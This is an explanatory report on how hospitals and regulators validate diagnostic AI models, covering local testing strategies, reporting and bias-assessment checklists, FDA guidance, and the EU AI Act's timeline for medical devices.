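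Confirming diagnoses is often the most expensive part of testing, and a hospital can reduce that work without losing much information. If the software has assessed 6,950 patients, 1,390 of them will have poor recordings. Dermatologists could confirm the diagnoses of all 1,390 and of a random quarter of the other 5,560. This requires 2,780 confirmations instead of 6,950 and still provides about 139 sick patients in each quality group.

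Several small hospitals can also run the same protocol and pool their results. Seven hospitals with 1,000 patients each would together have enough to measure accuracy on poor recordings. They should publish each hospital's results as well as the pooled results, because a good average can hide one hospital where the model fails.

If nobody can test the model on poor recordings, the hospital can send patients with such recordings to a doctor instead of using the model. It can also limit the model to phones it has been tested on. The hospital can keep its confirmed cases as a fixed test set and rerun the model on them whenever the manufacturer updates the software. This shows whether the update changed the model's answers, but not whether the hospital's patients or phones have changed.

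### One external validation or a test at every hospital

Researchers disagree about how much testing each hospital should repeat. Van Calster and colleagues regard one external validation as evidence about one place and time (see the first section). Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. They propose that each site test a model on its own patients before using it and regularly afterwards, much as software companies monitor programs after release. On this view, success at another hospital is not enough to justify using a model, and a model that fails elsewhere may still be useful at the hospital whose records trained it.

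The main argument against testing everywhere is cost. In *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data*, Sendak, Balu and Schulman (2017) put the cost of validating and installing one kidney-disease model at a US health system at nearly $220,000. Much of that was for installation, which a hospital pays for whether or not it tests the model. Confirming diagnoses also takes expert time. At ten minutes per patient, an expert needs about 230 hours to review 1,390 patients, and a hospital may use dozens of models.

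Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have done so. Requiring every hospital to test models locally could therefore deprive poorer hospitals of useful software, but having no requirement leaves their patients with untested models.

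Repeated small tests also produce false alarms. Suppose a hospital tests a model each year on 20 sick patients and drops it if it misses four or more. A model with a steady sensitivity of 90% would fail in 13% of years and would have about an even chance of failing at least once in five years.

The value of testing a model locally depends on how much its true accuracy varies between hospitals. Suppose its sensitivity averages 90% across many hospitals, and a new hospital tests it on 20 patients with the disease, which gives a result with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The best estimate for the new hospital is a weighted average of the general figure and its own result. If true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 2 points, the local result should get a weight of only about 8%, and the test was hardly worth doing. If the standard deviation is 10 points,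 the local result should get about 69%.

A single external validation cannot show how much a model's accuracy varies between hospitals, but results from many sites can. Google's eye-screening system kept its accuracy in a large Indian sample covering 45 sites, so an expensive test at a similar clinic would be hard to justify. The lupus models had a prediction interval for sensitivity of 32% to 99%, so a hospital adopting one of them would learn a lot from even a small local test. It therefore makes sense to require several external validations before a model is sold, and to base the size of the local test on how much their results vary. Every hospital should still run the 20-patient check, because a broken file conversion can make a model fail there even if it has worked at all the other sites.

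### What researchers must report

A hospital that cannot run a large test has to rely on published ones. Several checklists set out what papers reporting these tests should contain. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items to STARD 2015, the existing checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. More than 240 people helped choose the items, which cover how researchers handled their datasets, how they evaluated the model, and whether it is biased against some groups.

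TRIPOD+AI covers all kinds of prediction models, and CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging. The table compares how these two and STARD-AI address the faults that matter most here. STARD-AI's entries on exclusions and failed outputs come from the 2015 checklist it builds on.

| Checklist | Data quality | Exclusions | Failed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI (2025) | How researchers assembled and handled the dataset | Eligibility criteria, whether patients were consecutive, a diagram of who dropped out | How researchers treated indeterminate and missing results |
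| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Data preparation and quality checks, and whether these were similar across social groups | Eligibility criteria and reasons for omitting data | How users should handle poor or unavailable inputs in practice |
| CLAIM (2024) | How staff acquired the images and how software processed them | Criteria, and the number of patients or examinations excluded | Analysis of the model's wrong answers |

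TRIPOD+AI's requirement on poor inputs is the most useful of these to a hospital because it covers what to do with a blurred image in the clinic. CLAIM's analysis of wrong answers does not clearly cover images for which the software returned no answer. A paper could follow all three checklists without reporting accuracy at each level of input quality.

Studies often omit items on reporting checklists. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Koçak, Köse and colleagues, 2025) combined earlier reviews that had scored 421 imaging studies against the 2020 version of CLAIM. The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it, and at least half of the studies lacked 11 of the 42 items. Compliance was higher after the checklist appeared in 2020 but showed no sign of further improvement from 2020 to 2024. More than half of the studies came from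 a single review in neuroradiology, so the figures may not represent imaging as a whole. They also don't cover the 2024 version of CLAIM, which has 44 items.

A complete report can describe a badly designed study, so reviewers use a separate kind of tool to judge whether a study's design makes its results misleading. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates a 2019 tool for prediction models. It has 16 questions about developing a model and 18 about testing it, covering the patients and data sources, the inputs, the diagnosis and the analysis. Reviewers also judge whether the study's patients, inputs and diagnoses match those in the intended use. A study of well-framed daytime photographs could have a low risk of bias and still be a poor match for an emergency department at night.

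In *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021) applied the 2019 version to machine-learning papers from 2018 and 2019, excluding models that read images. They rated 148 of 171 analyses (87%) at high risk of bias. Nineteen of the analyses were external validations, and the table shows how these were rated on the questions closest to data quality.

| Question about the external validation | Yes or probably yes | No or probably no | Not enough information |
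|---|---|---|---|
| Were all inclusions and exclusions appropriate? | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| Were the inputs measured similarly for everyone? | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Did the analysis include all enrolled patients? | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Did researchers handle missing data appropriately? | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Were there enough patients with the outcome? | 8 | 8 | 3 |

The reviewers found no clear errors in how the validations handled exclusions, but for 12 of the 19 they could not tell what had been done. Those papers are several years old, and the sample of external validations is small. Moons and colleagues still describe most published prediction models as poor quality, which was one reason for the update.

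Reviewers of diagnostic tests have mainly used QUADAS-2, a 2011 tool that predates modern AI. *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI* (2024) sets out the plan for an AI version, QUADAS-AI. While preparing it, the team found that just over half of the reviews of AI diagnostic accuracy had used QUADAS-2. They aimed to finish the new tool by the end of 2024, but it is unclear whether they have published it.

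More checklists will not necessarily lead to better tests. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026), a review of 46 frameworks identified by February 2026, classed 88% as meant for research rather than clinical use. Only 11.4% both required independent outside data and addressed study design.

### Device regulation in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a diagnostic model as a medical device. According to *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025), the agency's January 2025 draft covers managing these products from design to use, including their data, their risks and the documents manufacturers submit. The draft recommends that manufacturers explain how they collected and labelled their data and show that the patients in their test data resemble those the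 device is intended for.

That document was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026 but moved it to its top-priority list for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, so it could appear by the end of September 2027. Even in the final version, the recommendations would not be legally binding on manufacturers.

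The FDA finalized separate guidance on planned changes to AI devices in August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). A manufacturer can describe future updates in its application, such as retraining on new data, and then make them without applying again. The model a hospital tested may therefore change with the regulator's permission, which is a good reason to keep a fixed set of local test cases.

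There is little trial evidence for products already on the market. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 authorised devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had posted results, and only three had trials that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Lunde blames the cost of multi-hospital trials, weak financial incentives and a route to market based on similarity to an older device.

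The count means that a hospital will seldom find a registered prospective trial of the product it wants to buy, let alone one that reports accuracy on poor recordings. The other 1,323 devices may still be accurate and may have been tested, since manufacturers can support an application with retrospective tests and the search may have missed trials that did not name the product.

Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb argues that Congress should write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than treat them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes the opinion piece in which he makes this argument.

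### The European Union's AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the data that developers use to train, tune and test high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and take account of the setting in which people will use the system. A developer who trained a model only on carefully posed photographs would struggle to justify selling it to emergency departments.

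Article 26 also places duties on hospitals. An organisation that controls the input to a high-risk system must ensure that the input is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A department that sends dim, cropped phone pictures to a model designed for clinic photographs could fail to meet this requirement.

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules will cover AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the Act's other list, which covers uses such as those in employment. The EU had planned to have everything in force by August 2027, but it postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards, which would tell developers how to comply in practice,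 were late. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others for high-risk systems are still unfinished.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, introduced the postponement. It also made two changes that affect testing. The European Commission can limit the Act's overlapping duties where the law on a particular product protects people equally well. Hospitals that use high-risk systems may also process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow the safeguards. That would let a hospital check whether skin photographs are lower in quality, or the model less accurate, for patients with darker skin.

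The most disputed point was whether medical devices should be in the high-risk category at all. The deal that negotiators reached in May 2026 kept them there, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) had argued for a single set of requirements within existing device law, so that companies would not face parallel obligations, and it objected to the deal. In March, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) had warned that a proposal to move devices out of the main regime would leave them labelled high-risk without meaningful obligations, and that copying the requirements into device law would not close the gap.

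A separate reform of the EU's device laws has reopened the question of whether the high-risk requirements will apply to diagnostic models. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would exempt AI medical devices from those requirements but let the Commission add specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The European Parliament's public health committee has kept most of the reform as proposed, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU, and must then agree a final text with the member states. If the Commission's original version becomes law and takes effect before August 2028, Article 10 will never apply to diagnostic models sold as medical devices.
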